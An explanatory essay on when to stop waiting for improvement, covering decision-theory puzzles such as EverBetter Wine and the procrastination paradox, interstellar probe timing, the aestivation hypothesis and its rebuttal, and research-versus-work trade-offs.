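The danger formula gives an awkward result if waiting is perfectly safe, working is not, and the owner doesn't care when the job is done. When a is zero, the best length of the work is also zero. No computer can do 120 months of work in zero time, but if growth continues, a later computer always comes closer. An owner who waits 180 months can do the job in three and a half days, and one who waits 198 months needs less than two. Each later start has a slightly better chance of success, so an owner who always takes the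 better option never starts. Kennedy's incentive trap looks similar, but in his case extra waiting eventually delays the arrival.

The philosopher John Pollock gave a simpler example in a 1983 paper, quoted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013). Unlike most fine wine, which eventually goes bad, EverBetter Wine keeps improving forever. Pollock asked when we should drink it. For someone who will live forever and is in no hurry, drinking it tomorrow is always better than drinking it today. But someone who always waits never drinks the wine, which is worse than drinking it on any day.

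Charitable trusts raise a more practical version of this problem. Landesman (1995), in *When to Terminate a Charitable Trust?*, described the dilemma of people who want to do as much good as possible but face an endless series of better options with no best one. The donor in *The philanthropist's paradox* tells the executors of a trust to keep the money invested until spending it will do the most good. If the investment keeps growing, the executors never spend the money and it helps nobody.

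Endless delay can be worse than getting nothing. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, put Donald Trump in Purgatory, where God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends one in Hell. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. The next evening God offers him two more days in Heaven if he first spends another day in Hell. Trump accepts every such offer, so he spends eternity in Hell while the number of days he is owed in Heaven keeps growing. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) has a similar case in which an agent can either tap a reservoir or maintain it for another step. If the agent expects to have unlimited time, it never taps the reservoir and keeps maintaining it at a loss.

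The obvious fault in Trump's reasoning is that he judges each offer by itself, without asking what he will do about the next one. Arntzenius and colleagues accept this diagnosis but don't think it is enough, because a person who does look ahead still has no best day to stop.

### Ways to stop waiting

The simplest solution to endless delay is a limit on improvement. If the wine reaches its best after 30 years and stays there, its owner has no reason to keep it longer. In the charity case, the limit may be on need. *The philanthropist's paradox* suggests that a trust could eventually hold enough to solve all the world's problems, and should then spend the money. This fails if the cost of solving them grows faster than the investment. Even then, according to the essay, the universe will presumably end at some point, and the money has to go to somebody before it does.

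Real delays have nearer limits than those distant dates. Moller (2006), in *Should we let people starve*, sets out the case for putting off aid to the poor. Invested money grows and medicines get cheaper, so a donation could save more people later than it would today. He then considers whether this means waiting forever. He thinks people may largely end easily preventable deaths within the next few centuries, after which the money would come too late. A donor can also be fairly sure that a will leaving money to UNICEF will have its intended effect, but much less sure about a trust that pays out in a thousand years. Someone who would rather save 100 people for certain than take a 50 per cent chance of saving 201 therefore has another reason not to wait so long.

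Moller grants that indefinite delay might still be the most plausible consequence of the argument. But his replies bring in drawbacks of waiting that were missing from the wine puzzle. He also notes that people saved now can help build a healthier and more productive society, which saves others later. Aid given today may therefore earn a return too, and the donor has a reason to wait only if the investment would earn more.

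#### A limit on how much the outcome can matter

Another proposal is to limit the utility function, the measure of how much an agent values each outcome, so that no outcome can be worth more than some fixed amount. A limit alone doesn't produce a best date to stop waiting. If each decade of ageing halves the distance between EverBetter Wine and perfection, the wine's value has an upper limit, but waiting longer always brings it closer to that limit.

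The limit eventually makes further waiting almost worthless. If perfection scores 100 and the wine starts at zero, it reaches 99.2 after 70 years, and another decade adds only 0.4. Arntzenius and colleagues say that a person choosing among such options can follow the vague but useful guideline of picking a very large number. They find that even this guideline is unavailable when utility is unbounded, because no finite number comes close to the top.

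A bounded value also makes the answer sensitive to small risks. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that somebody will break the bottle, the owner should drink the wine after about 30 years. Cutting that chance to 0.1 per cent delays the best date only to about 61 years, which suggests that the puzzle depends largely on the complete absence of risk.

Arntzenius and colleagues would still prefer not to require bounded utility. They call a ban on infinite options or unbounded values a "craven line of retreat", to be taken only as a last resort. Their example is Methuselah, who would give up a guaranteed dollar for any chance of a longer life, however small, if it added enough years. His preferences seem coherent, and a bounded utility function can't represent them. That is a good reason not to call him irrational, but a weaker reason to give a machine the same preferences, because its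 designer can choose them.

#### Settling for good enough

Anyone who has to drink the wine eventually must choose a day knowing that the next would have been better. Philosophers call accepting an adequate option "satisficing". A philosopher on the website AskPhilosophers considered someone who may name any finite payoff. Asking for more would always have been rational, but failing to do so is not necessarily irrational, since people often settle for less than the maximum without seeming unreasonable.

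Someone who settles for good enough still has to decide what counts as enough. For the bounded wine, 99 per cent of perfection is a natural place to stop, but when a reward grows forever, any threshold is arbitrary and a higher one would have produced a better result. Arntzenius and colleagues suggest ranking the choices instead of asking which one is rational. Asking for two years of life is better than asking for one, and three is better still. On this view, some choices are better than others and never choosing is the worst, but there is no correct choice.

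#### Binding plans

A threshold helps only if the agent keeps to it. Arntzenius and colleagues illustrate this with an apple that Satan has cut into infinitely many pieces. Eve decides one at a time whether to take each piece. She may take any finite number, but if she takes infinitely many she must leave the Garden of Eden. Taking one more piece never turns a finite number into an infinite one, so each piece looks worth taking, and Eve takes them all and has to leave.

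If Eve can commit herself irrevocably to taking the first million pieces and no others, she gets a million pieces and stays in the Garden. A plan she can revise doesn't help, because after the millionth piece the argument for taking another is as good as before. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that if Eve can't bind herself, and knows that her present choice won't influence later ones, rationality requires her to take every piece. They blame her expulsion on her inability to bind herself, not on her reasoning.

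Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects that defence, which depends on the principle that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents who can't bind themselves. Meacham argues that the principle has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and that we should give it up. The dispute matters less to someone designing an agent than it does to Eve, because the designer has the same reason to build in a way of keeping to a plan whether the fault lies in the rule or in the agent's lack of self-control.

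Binding is harder to accept when the agent's values change during the wait. *The philanthropist's paradox* describes a donor who cares only about people alive at the time of the decision. In 2017 this donor has a reason to invest for a while, but not until everyone alive that year has died. Suppose the money doubles every 50 years, 1 per cent of the 2017 population dies each year, and the good done is proportional to the number still alive. The best plan is to spend the money after about 28 years, when the number of survivors is falling by the same percentage each year as the money is growing. Waiting 50 years, as the essay suggests, would be no better than giving at once, because twice the money would reach half as many people.

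By the time the chosen date arrives, new people have been born. The donor now cares about them too, and by the same reasoning should invest for longer. If this happens often enough, the money goes to the far future, where the donor thought in 2017 that it would do no good at all. A legally binding instruction to spend the money on a fixed date prevents this, but the donor will later resent the instruction, and the essay offers no better solution.

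### The button that nobody presses

In these puzzles the agent delays because waiting makes the reward larger. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the theory of advanced AI, found that an agent can also delay forever when it gains nothing by waiting.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe what they call the procrastination paradox. An agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. It reasons that if it does nothing now, at the next step it will either press the button or have proved that the button will be pressed anyway. Since its goal would be achieved either way, it does nothing. The agent is in the same situation at every later step, so the button is never pressed.

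A reader of *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* compared the agent's reasoning to a proof by induction without a base case. Each step relies on the next, and none relies on anyone actually pressing the button. The problem disappears if there is a last step, because an agent that reaches it has no successor and must press the button itself, so every earlier agent was right to trust its successors.

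*The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that describes the fault more precisely. It concerns an infinite series of logical theories, each of which proves that everything the next one proves is true. Such theories can hold only of "nonstandard" number systems, which contain extra numbers larger than all the ordinary ones. In such a system, it can be true that somebody presses the button at some step even though nobody presses it at any step an agent could reach by counting.

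The agent could avoid the delay by not trusting its later self, but an AI needs some of that trust to improve its own program. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, the agent changes its program only if it can prove that the change is at least as good as a default action. To approve a new version that follows the same policy, it has to assume that whatever the new version proves is true. If both versions use the same system of logic, then by Gödel's and Löb's theorems this assumption makes the system inconsistent, so it can prove anything. Without the assumption, the agent presses the button but can't justify even obviously safe changes to itself, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

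Fallenstein and Soares discuss two partial solutions. In the first, each new version uses a slightly weaker logic than the version that approved it, so an agent that starts seven levels up can approve only seven rewrites. The second lets the rewrites continue indefinitely, but each version can take on trust only claims that a finite calculation would refute if they were false, such as "the AI does not destroy the world in the first thousand steps". The claim that someone will eventually press the button doesn't qualify, because no finite number of steps without a press can refute it.

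Discounting makes this limited trust useful. If the agent discounts later rewards enough that their total is finite, everything after a given step can change the total by at most a known amount, which shrinks towards zero as the step gets later. The agent can then compare two plans through a series of finite calculations. Discounting didn't change the start date of the 120-month job, where each delay already had a drawback, but for the button it is the only reason not to keep waiting.

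Another reader of the same post doubted whether this matters outside problems with infinite time, since endless postponement seems impossible in a finite world. The reply was that a person sees at once that the button has to be pressed now, even in the infinite case, so a theory that doesn't reach this conclusion fails to capture something about good reasoning. Fallenstein and Soares also point out that a system based on probabilities instead of proofs runs into almost the same paradox. For an agent with a real deadline, though, the reader's doubt seems right, and the agent needs an accurate idea of when its time runs out.

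Computer scientists had earlier met a similar problem with a program that has to send a message over an unreliable connection. *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* has the sender assume that it will never do anything it doesn't do now. The sender then transmits the message in every round, since every earlier copy may have been lost. The same assumption would get the button pressed at the first step, but it would also make the owner of the EverBetter Wine open the bottle today, when the wine is at its worst.

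## Settling distant galaxies and computing in a colder universe

Time never runs out in the wine and button puzzles, but physics sets limits in two other cases with extremely long waits. A delay of a million years might be sensible before settling distant galaxies, and three researchers have proposed waiting about a trillion years before computing on the largest scale.

### A mission to every reachable galaxy

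The expansion of the universe is speeding up, so most of the galaxies astronomers can see are already too far away for anything leaving Earth to reach. Even light leaving today can reach only galaxies that are now within about 15 billion light-years. That limit shrinks by about a light-year every year, so slightly more than one galaxy a year moves permanently out of reach.

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in 2013 that this is no reason to hurry. He thought a civilisation should take its time and then travel very fast, even leaving aside the danger that it might destroy itself by rushing. Losing one galaxy a year matters little when billions remain, and stars radiate away only a little of the energy in their mass. But a small gain in speed adds up over a voyage of billions of years.

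Armstrong's figures come from *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), which models how a civilisation could launch probes to every galaxy within reach. Machines would take Mercury apart in about 31 years and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. The swarm would power electromagnetic guns that fire probes straight at their targets. Each probe would carry a 30-gram machine able to copy itself using material it found on arrival. Launching the whole fleet would take at most six hours of the swarm's output. With 500-tonne machines, it would take up to 11,400 years, still very short compared with the voyage.

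Stopping is harder than starting, because a probe has to carry its own brakes. If a rocket's exhaust leaves at speed u, a probe travelling at speed v needs

mass before braking = mass after braking × ((c + v)/(c − v))^(c/2u)

where c is again the speed of light. Armstrong and Sandberg took u to be about 4 per cent of light speed for nuclear fission, 8 per cent for fusion and 57 per cent for a rocket that burns antimatter. Stopping 30 grams from 99 per cent of light speed would then take a 3.2-kilogram antimatter probe or a fusion probe of more than a billion tonnes. A fission probe would need one and a half times the mass of Jupiter. They therefore matched each engine with a speed it could handle and rounded the masses up.

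| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Braking engine | Mass of probe | Farthest galaxy reached (light-years away today) | Galaxies within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Fission | 35 tonnes | 4.0 billion | 116 million |
| 80% | Fusion | 15 tonnes | 7.6 billion | 762 million |
| 99% | Antimatter | 5 kg | 13.3 billion | 4.13 billion |

The fastest probe travels twice as fast as the slowest and can reach 36 times as many galaxies. This is partly because the number of galaxies grows with the cube of the distance. The rest of the difference comes from cosmic expansion, which carries the destination away during the trip and slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies it passes. A fast probe covers more of its route before this happens.

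Armstrong and Sandberg identify rocket efficiency and the amount of dust between galaxies as weak points in their model. At 99 per cent of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram would destroy a probe. They allowed for 40 probes per galaxy so that at least one should get through. The number needed rises exponentially with the density of dust, so if there were ten times as many dangerous grains, the farthest galaxies would need hundreds of trillions of probes each. Better shielding may be worth waiting for, but dust could also limit the speed of probes in a way that research cannot overcome.

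### How long to wait for a faster ship

Suppose a ship can leave now at speed v1, or a faster one can leave after a delay d at speed v2. Over a distance L, the first takes L/v1 and the second arrives after d + L/v2. The second is earlier if

L × (1/v1 − 1/v2) > d

*Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) gives this condition for groups competing to settle the universe. It is the rule for a single jump in computer speed, with the travel time L/v1 as the job length. If distance is in light-years and speeds are fractions of the speed of light, it gives the longest delay, in years, that a faster ship can make up.

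| Trip | Distance (light-years) | Delay repaid by going from 80% to 99% | Delay repaid by going from 99% to 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Centauri | 4.3 | 1 year | 2 weeks |
| Across the Milky Way | 100,000 | 24,000 years | 910 years |
| Andromeda galaxy | 2.5 million | 600,000 years | 23,000 years |
| A distant galaxy | 1 billion | 240 million years | 9 million years |

A speed increase that justifies waiting 240 million years to leave for a distant galaxy hardly justifies waiting a year to leave for the nearest star system. Armstrong's example was a million-year wait for an extra 0.1 per cent of speed. If that means going from 99 to 99.1 per cent of the speed of light, the later ship catches up after about 980 million light-years. Only about one in 2,500 of the galaxies it can reach is closer than that, so waiting means arriving sooner at nearly all of them.

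The condition treats the distance as fixed. In an expanding universe the slower ship loses more time, because the distance keeps growing during its longer trip. For the galaxy a billion light-years away, the longest delay that a ship travelling at 99 per cent of light speed can make up against one at 80 per cent rises from 240 million years to about 260 million. If the galaxy is more than 7.6 billion light-years away, a ship that coasts all the way at 80 per cent never arrives, so the two arrival dates can't be compared. A faster ship is then worth waiting for as long as it can still reach the galaxy when it leaves.

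A probe can also go farther without a faster launch if it stops along the way, builds a new launcher from local materials and sets off again at full speed. Sandberg reports Armstrong's calculations for probes that do this every billion years. At half the speed of light, the stops extend a probe's range by 86 per cent, to almost exactly that of a probe that leaves at 80 per cent of light speed and never stops. At 80 per cent of light speed, the stops add 60 per cent, bringing the range to about 12 billion light-years, compared with 13.3 billion for the antimatter probe.

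Intermediate stops weaken the case for waiting. A civilisation that wants to reach a galaxy 10 billion light-years away could send fusion probes now and let them stop on the way, although they would arrive later than antimatter probes launched soon afterwards. The stops also let engineers at home partly upgrade the project after launch, because radio signals travel faster than any probe and could carry better designs to the planned stops.

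### Rivals and nearby stars

Armstrong's advice suits a unified civilisation with no competitors. If another group leaves early in slower ships, it will reach nearby space first, and may then keep latecomers out or copy their technology. How much space it gets depends on the speeds of the early and late ships.

Suppose one group leaves now at 95 per cent of light speed and another leaves a million years later at 99 per cent. The later group overtakes the early one about 23.5 million light-years out, which is the delay divided by (1/0.95 − 1/0.99). The early group arrives first at any destination closer than that, and the later group arrives first at any destination farther away. Someone who replied to Armstrong put the crossover at 40,000 light-years by multiplying the delay by the difference in speed. That is only how far the later group gains in a million years of travel, and the early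 group has a lead of 950,000 light-years when the later one sets out.

The mistake matters a good deal to the early group, which would get only part of the Milky Way within 40,000 light-years but gets all of it, along with Andromeda and their neighbours, within 23.5 million. The patient group still seems to have won, because a sphere of that size holds only about two dozen galaxies at average density, and a ship travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light can reach four billion.

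But the early group does not have to keep using its first ships, and it could well be the first to build the faster ship. It could cross the Milky Way in a little over 100,000 years. It would then have almost 900,000 years left before its rival set out, and hundreds of billions of stars to supply energy, materials and places to do research.

Sandberg works out a smaller version of this plan, in which two groups in the same solar system race to a destination 200 light-years away. One group has 80 per cent of the system's resources and can travel at 83 per cent of light speed, arriving in 240 years. The other can reach only 55 per cent of light speed and would need 361 years to get there directly. If the weaker group first sends ships to nearby stars and uses the resources there to power a much faster launch, it can arrive in 214 years, 26 years before its rival.

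The plan works because the volume of space within reach, and so the supply of resources, grows with the cube of the time spent gathering them. If the weaker group gathers resources for less than seven years, it doesn't collect enough. After more than 40 years, it can't make up the stronger group's lead even at the speed of light.

Those figures assume that the group can use new resources as soon as it reaches them. Sandberg warns that a long delay between arriving and using the resources could defeat the plan, and his earlier work with Armstrong put this delay at around 40 years. Adding 40 years to the 214 would make the weaker group lose by 14 years. Over millions of light-years, the same delay would hardly matter. Sandberg also points out that the stronger group has made an obvious mistake, since it could have sent faster ships to the same nearby stars and then continued from there. If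 two groups start together with equal technology and neither can surprise the other, the one with more resources wins. He therefore thinks a weaker group might do best to launch early and secretly.

Settling nearby first also makes sense without a rival. Armstrong recommended waiting, except for the closest galaxies. For the first million years, the Milky Way's stars are more useful than those galaxies, since even Andromeda is 2.5 million light-years away. A civilisation can settle these stars while it develops ships for longer voyages. Sandberg found that this first stage could be quite short, because the radius from which the civilisation must collect resources grows only as roughly the cube root of the energy it wants to give each probe.

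If settling the universe is this easy, we might expect another civilization to have done it already. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us by now from more than 2.5 million galaxies. Yet astronomers have seen no sign of other civilizations. The physicist Enrico Fermi reportedly asked where everybody is, and one proposed answer is that other civilizations are waiting.

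### Sleeping until the universe cools

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) suggest in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that older civilisations have already spread through large regions of space and then gone to sleep until the universe is colder. They call this the aestivation hypothesis, after the biological term for sleeping through a hot summer.

The reason for waiting is the energy cost of erasing information. According to a principle discovered by the physicist Rolf Landauer, erasing one bit uses at least

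energy = k × T × ln 2

Here k is a constant of nature and T is the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the waste heat. At half the temperature, the same energy can erase twice as many bits. In principle, computers can avoid most of this energy use by running calculations that can be undone step by step and so erase nothing. But they must still erase bits when they correct errors or clear memory for reuse.

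The faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, now at 2.7 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), sets the lowest temperature available everywhere. As the universe expands, the radiation's temperature falls by a factor of e about every 15 billion years. After roughly a trillion years it will level off at less than 3 × 10^−30 kelvin, because the accelerating expansion produces faint radiation at that temperature. A joule will then be enough for about 10^30 times as many erasures as it is today. The energy in the Earth's mass could then power more computation than burning the entire observable universe could now.

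A sleeping civilisation wants to get as much computation as it can from a fixed store of energy, no matter when it finishes, whereas Kennedy's settlers wanted to arrive as early as possible. Nobody needs to do any research during the wait, because the universe cools by itself. The temperature eventually stops falling, so the civilisation has a reason to stop waiting, unlike the owner of the EverBetter Wine.

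The factor of 10^30 is an upper limit, because computers give off heat and a civilisation that uses its energy quickly will be much warmer than the sky around it. Sandberg and colleagues consider a civilisation that spreads its computers across a region 50 million parsecs (163 million light-years) in radius. If it has to use up the ordinary matter of a supercluster of galaxies before protons decay, which they assume takes 10^33 years in this example, its working temperature is about 8 millionths of a kelvin. That makes each joule about 350,000 times as useful as it is today.

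Below about a hundred-millionth of a kelvin, quantum effects cause more errors than heat does, so further cooling doesn't help much with error correction. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that civilisations might wake when the sky reaches this temperature, in about 270 billion years. They consider a system at that temperature more realistic than one at the final minimum, and its gain per joule is about 270 million. Both gains are very large but far smaller than 10^30.

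### The price of such a long wait

Even a trillionfold gain may not justify waiting if it comes slowly enough. While the sky is cooling, the amount of computation a joule can power grows by only one part in 15 billion each year. By the rule for rewards that grow during a wait, a civilisation that discounts each calendar year by more than that should use its energy now. Similarly, if the chance of losing the whole energy store in any given year is greater than one in 15 billion, the risk outweighs the gain from another year of cooling.

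Sandberg and colleagues reply that the wait should be measured by the time the civilisation's members experience. Those members might exist as software that they can pause, in which case a trillion years would pass in an instant for them. Sandberg and colleagues also expect mature civilisations to have removed most threats to their survival. Automatic guards could stop rivals and impatient members from using the store, and enough backup copies could keep the guards working.

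Pausing answers the objection about impatience better than the one about danger. It removes the boredom of a long wait, but accidents and attacks can still happen during it. The wait would require a level of security that nobody has any experience of, for about 70 times the present age of the universe.

The hypothesis also makes a prediction that astronomers can check. A civilisation saving energy for the far future should try to prevent its loss. A typical star radiates away only about 0.07 per cent of its mass over its lifetime, so letting stars shine wastes little if the civilisation can later turn the remaining mass into energy. Collisions between galaxies, however, can eject large amounts of matter into space. A civilisation that wanted to keep all its mass could prevent these collisions by moving whole galaxies, which would be very easy to see.

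Astronomers haven't seen this. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that any sleeping civilisations near us probably care only about their own galaxy or supercluster, or don't mind if their territory breaks up into regions that can no longer communicate. A post announcing their paper, *Hidden universal expansion*, concedes that it is hard to say why sleepers would hide, since their machines ought to be gathering gas and keeping stars from drifting out of galaxies.

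An even simpler difficulty is that saving nearly everything is almost as good as saving everything. If the computation a civilisation can do later is proportional to the energy it has left, using 1 per cent now reduces the later total by 1 per cent. A civilisation with even a slight interest in the present would accept that loss, and 1 per cent of the energy in a supercluster could power a great deal of visible activity.

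### The case for computing now

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that the reason for sleeping is mistaken. Charles Bennett is a physicist who helped found the theory of reversible computing, in which each step can be undone. Before publishing, the three sent Sandberg a summary of the original argument, which he confirmed was fair.

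They begin by explaining where the temperature in Landauer's formula comes from. A random bit contains entropy, or disorder. Erasing the bit cannot destroy that entropy, so the computer has to move it elsewhere. If the only place to put it is the radiation filling the sky, the computer must release heat into the sky equal to the entropy multiplied by the sky's temperature. Waiting for a colder sky then saves energy, as Sandberg and colleagues say.

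But entropy can go into anything that can hold more of it. If a hot block of metal and a cold one are both insulated from the sky, heat flowing from the hot block to the cold one can drive an engine, and the engine can erase bits by moving their entropy into the cold block. This continues until both blocks reach the same temperature. The number of bits erased depends on how much more entropy the pair could hold at the start, not on the temperature of the sky.

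Bennett and colleagues call this spare room negentropy. One bit of it erases one bit of error, whether it is used today or in a trillion years. The present universe has vast amounts of negentropy because its matter is far from settling at one temperature. As long as the civilisation keeps the entropy inside matter that it controls, it can in principle reverse the process later. Using negentropy now therefore doesn't reduce what the civilisation can gain when the universe is colder.

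Waiting starts to matter only when the civilisation has brought everything it controls to a single temperature. All that is left to exploit then is the difference between this store and the colder sky. If the store has heat capacity C and temperature T(store), and the sky is at temperature T(sky), the number of bits it can erase before the two are equally cold is

bits = C/(k ln 2) × (x − 1 − ln x), where x = T(store)/T(sky)

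Suppose the store is ten times as warm as the sky, so x is 10 and the part of the formula in the second pair of brackets is 6.7. If the civilisation waits until the sky is 100 times colder, x rises to 1,000 and that part rises to 992, so the civilisation can erase about 148 times as many bits.

A civilisation that runs its engine at once and then cools along with the sky gets almost nothing from the later cooling. The yield from each small drop in temperature depends on the square of the drop. Halving the size of the drops doubles their number but quarters the yield of each, so the total shrinks towards zero as the drops get smaller. Sandberg and colleagues are right about this situation, but Bennett and colleagues point out that today's universe, which has hot stars and cold dust, is very different.

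Even then, the civilisation could put off waiting. It could use spare matter to build a large insulated box around part of the sky's radiation. The trapped radiation would be colder than the store, so an engine running between them could erase more bits. The entropy would go into the box instead of escaping, so the civilisation could recover it later. It could keep building boxes until it ran out of matter, and would then have to wait for the sky to cool.

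The cooling sky therefore gives a civilisation a reason to control as much matter as possible, including matter too cold and uniform for any other use. That would make the empty sky harder to explain. Bennett and colleagues suggest, not very seriously, that dark matter might be most of the universe's matter, stored by a civilisation for later use.

### Whether the case for sleeping survives

Sandberg and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. They acknowledged that an ordered store of something other than energy could be used to erase bits, but added that making one would presumably take work unless the civilisation found an unused one. In Universe Today's *Maybe the Aliens Aren't Hiding, they're Sleeping*, Sandberg says that waiting is best unless there is "some magical energy source or entropy sink". The entropy sink that Bennett and colleagues describe is ordinary matter at different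 temperatures.

A civilisation can use these natural stores first and still collect the later gain of 10^30, so the stores' relatively small size doesn't justify sleeping. A defender of sleeping would have to show that working now spoils something needed later. Real engines might do this, since they leak heat, and heat that escapes into the sky is lost. The rebuttal assumes nearly perfect engines and insulation. With poorer equipment, the civilisation would have some reason to put off part of its work, though how much would depend on the size of the leaks.

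Even in the one case where Bennett and colleagues accept that waiting helps, they are unsure whether a more realistic model would leave any reason to wait. Their model treats the sky as an unlimited heat sink, but the sky's radiation will thin out as the universe expands, and getting rid of heat will become extremely slow. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that at 10^−30 kelvin, a civilisation the size of a supercluster would need about 10^17 years to radiate away the entropy of a single erased bit.

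Their criticism also affects space settlement. Sandberg ended *Space races* by warning that groups that use their resources too early could lose a factor of 10^30, a figure he based on the aestivation paper. If Bennett and colleagues are right, early use is wasteful only when it lets entropy escape into the sky. Their criticism doesn't undermine Armstrong's advice to develop faster ships before leaving for distant galaxies. A million years of research would take only a millionth of the time the sky needs to cool, and the faster ships would bring more matter under the civilisation's control.

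## When the one who waits must also do the improving

Outside progress is improvement that happens regardless of what the one who waits does, such as the sky getting colder. Own progress is improvement that happens only if the one who waits works on it. Armstrong's faster ships are an example, because they will never exist unless somebody spends time developing them.

Someone who must improve the technology while waiting uses labour, money and equipment that could have gone into the job itself. The progress also stops when the work on it stops, so nobody can forecast it from elapsed time alone.

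### If everybody waits

Progress can be outside any one buyer's control and still depend on all the buyers together. Suppose a factory has made 1,000 machines, expects 1,000 orders this year, and can cut its price by 20 per cent each time its total output doubles. If all the customers buy, next year's price will be 20 per cent lower. If one customer waits, it will be 19.99 per cent lower, so that customer gets almost the whole discount without contributing to it. If they all wait, the price stays the same.

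Kennedy takes the growth rate as given in his calculation. He told the readers of Centauri Dreams that innovations are "a function of the growth rate and not something apart". On this view, faster ships are a by-product of a growing economy, and it matters little whether anyone is working on starships. In 2006 Kennedy named three major threats to growth: economic collapse, disease and natural disasters. In his 2013 paper he also considers hostile social forces, such as a future rejection of interest on money. A different kind of threat would arise if a civilisation stopped building spacecraft because it expected better ones.

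His view is reasonable for technology that other industries want anyway. One of his readers suggested that engineers might develop carbon nanotube wires for communications and later use them in a solar sail. But the same reader doubted that any need on Earth would produce an engine that explodes nuclear bombs behind a ship, so the people who want that engine will have to develop it themselves.

Historical growth rates are weak evidence about how quickly technology would improve in a civilisation that has decided to wait. The speeds in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, from steam locomotives to Voyager 1, all come from vehicles that were built and used, so they reflect progress made while people kept building.

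Economists have studied the same problem in firms deciding when to buy new equipment. In *On technological expectations* (1976), Nathan Rosenberg argued that a firm's decision to adopt an innovation depends heavily on what it expects to come next. A firm that seems irrationally slow to buy a machine may have good reason to expect a better one. Weiss tested a model of such decisions in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption* (1994) and found support for Rosenberg's argument.

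In *Technological expectations and adoption of improved technology*, Balcer and Lippman (1984) worked out when a firm should stop waiting for better technology. The firm knows what it can buy today but is unsure when something better will appear. It should buy the best available technology once its own equipment has fallen far enough behind. If a long time passes without an advance, it may also be right to buy a machine it earlier rejected, because it has revised its estimate of how soon the next advance will come. The model doesn't explain where advances come from, and the firm has no more control over them than an astronomer waiting for a faster computer.

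Other economists have modelled firms that wait for one another. Hoppe (2002), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, describes a model by Mariotti in which the first firm to adopt a technology reveals the technology's true quality to everyone else. Each firm would rather another went first, even though delay makes its profits worth less. In the outcome Mariotti studied, there is some chance that no firm ever adopts the technology. This is close to a collective incentive trap, except that the technology already exists and the firms lack information about it.

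Waiting can also slow the technology's improvement. The economist Paul David, in *Technology Diffusion, Public Policy, and Industrial Competitiveness*, notes that the promise of faster innovation can delay adoption, since firms fear that new equipment will soon be obsolete. He also stresses that technologies improve as they spread, partly because users find faults that the makers can correct. A government that announces a large research programme could therefore slow progress for a while, if customers respond by delaying purchases and manufacturers learn less from users as a result.

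Buyers don't usually all wait at once, because their needs differ. According to David, many new technologies are profitable at first for only some firms, and become profitable for others as they improve. People with short computing jobs have no reason to wait, so they buy today's computers, and their purchases help pay for the better computers that people with long jobs are waiting for. Space travel has short jobs too: even the record-setting Voyager 1 was built to visit planets a few years away. A civilisation could put off its first starship for centuries and still make progress towards it, provided that its shorter trips use technology that also helps with longer ones.

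### How long to keep improving

When progress comes from outside, waiting another day is worthwhile if it shortens the job by more than a day. The same rule applies when the one who waits must also make the improvements, except that the day goes to research instead of waiting. If the job would take J(s) days after s days of research, the total time is s + J(s) days. With steadily diminishing returns, the best time to stop is when another day of research would shorten the job by exactly one day.

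Suppose each day of improvement adds a tenth of the original speed. After s days the work goes 1 + s/10 times as fast, so a job that would take N days now takes

J(s) = N/(1 + s/10)

Going from normal speed to double speed halves the job, but the same increase from five times normal speed to six times saves only a sixth of what is left. The returns to research therefore diminish even though speed rises by the same amount every day. Setting the daily saving equal to one day gives

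best period of improvement = √(10N) − 10

length of the job when it starts = √(10N)

A 100-day job deserves about 22 days of improvement. It then takes another 31 and finishes on about day 53.

| Days of improvement | Days of work | Finish (day) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 67 | 72 |
| 10 | 50 | 60 |
| 22 | 31 | 53 |
| 40 | 20 | 60 |
| 90 | 10 | 100 |

The first day of improvement shortens the job by nine days, the 22nd by just over one, and the 23rd by slightly less than one. After 90 days of improvement, the method is very fast, but the owner has no time left to benefit from it.

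An 8-day job should start at once, because one day of improvement would shorten it to about 7.3 days, which saves less than the day it used. In this case, improving first saves time only on jobs longer than ten days.

The owner of a longer job should spend more time on improvement before starting. The work itself will also take longer, which isn't the case under steady exponential growth. For a 1,000-day job, the owner should spend 90 days on improvement, which cuts the work to 100 days. For very long jobs, the owner should divide the total time almost equally between improvement and work.

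### Research that pays off all at once

The day-by-day rule can fail when research produces nothing usable until the end. Suppose 40 days of research are certain to make the work five times as fast, but stopping any earlier brings no gain. An owner with a 100-day job who looked only one day ahead would see no benefit in researching, start the job immediately and finish on day 100. Doing all 40 days of research first would cut the job to 20 days, so it would finish on day 60.

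The owner has to compare the total time each plan takes, as with a sudden jump in computer speed. A fivefold gain takes 80 days off a 100-day job, so the research is worthwhile if it lasts less than 80 days. Once the research has begun, only the remaining research time counts against that saving. If the research takes 40 days, an owner who gives up on day 30 and starts the job with the old method finishes on day 130. Ten more days of research would have let the owner finish on day 60.

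Real research may also fail. If the owner finds out only on day 40 whether the new method works, the job finishes on day 60 if it does and on day 140 if it doesn't. The research then brings the average finish forward only if the chance of success is above 50 per cent. If the first ten days of research show whether the method will work, failure means finishing on day 110, and a chance above 20 per cent is enough. It therefore makes sense to begin with the part of the research most likely to show that the method won't work.

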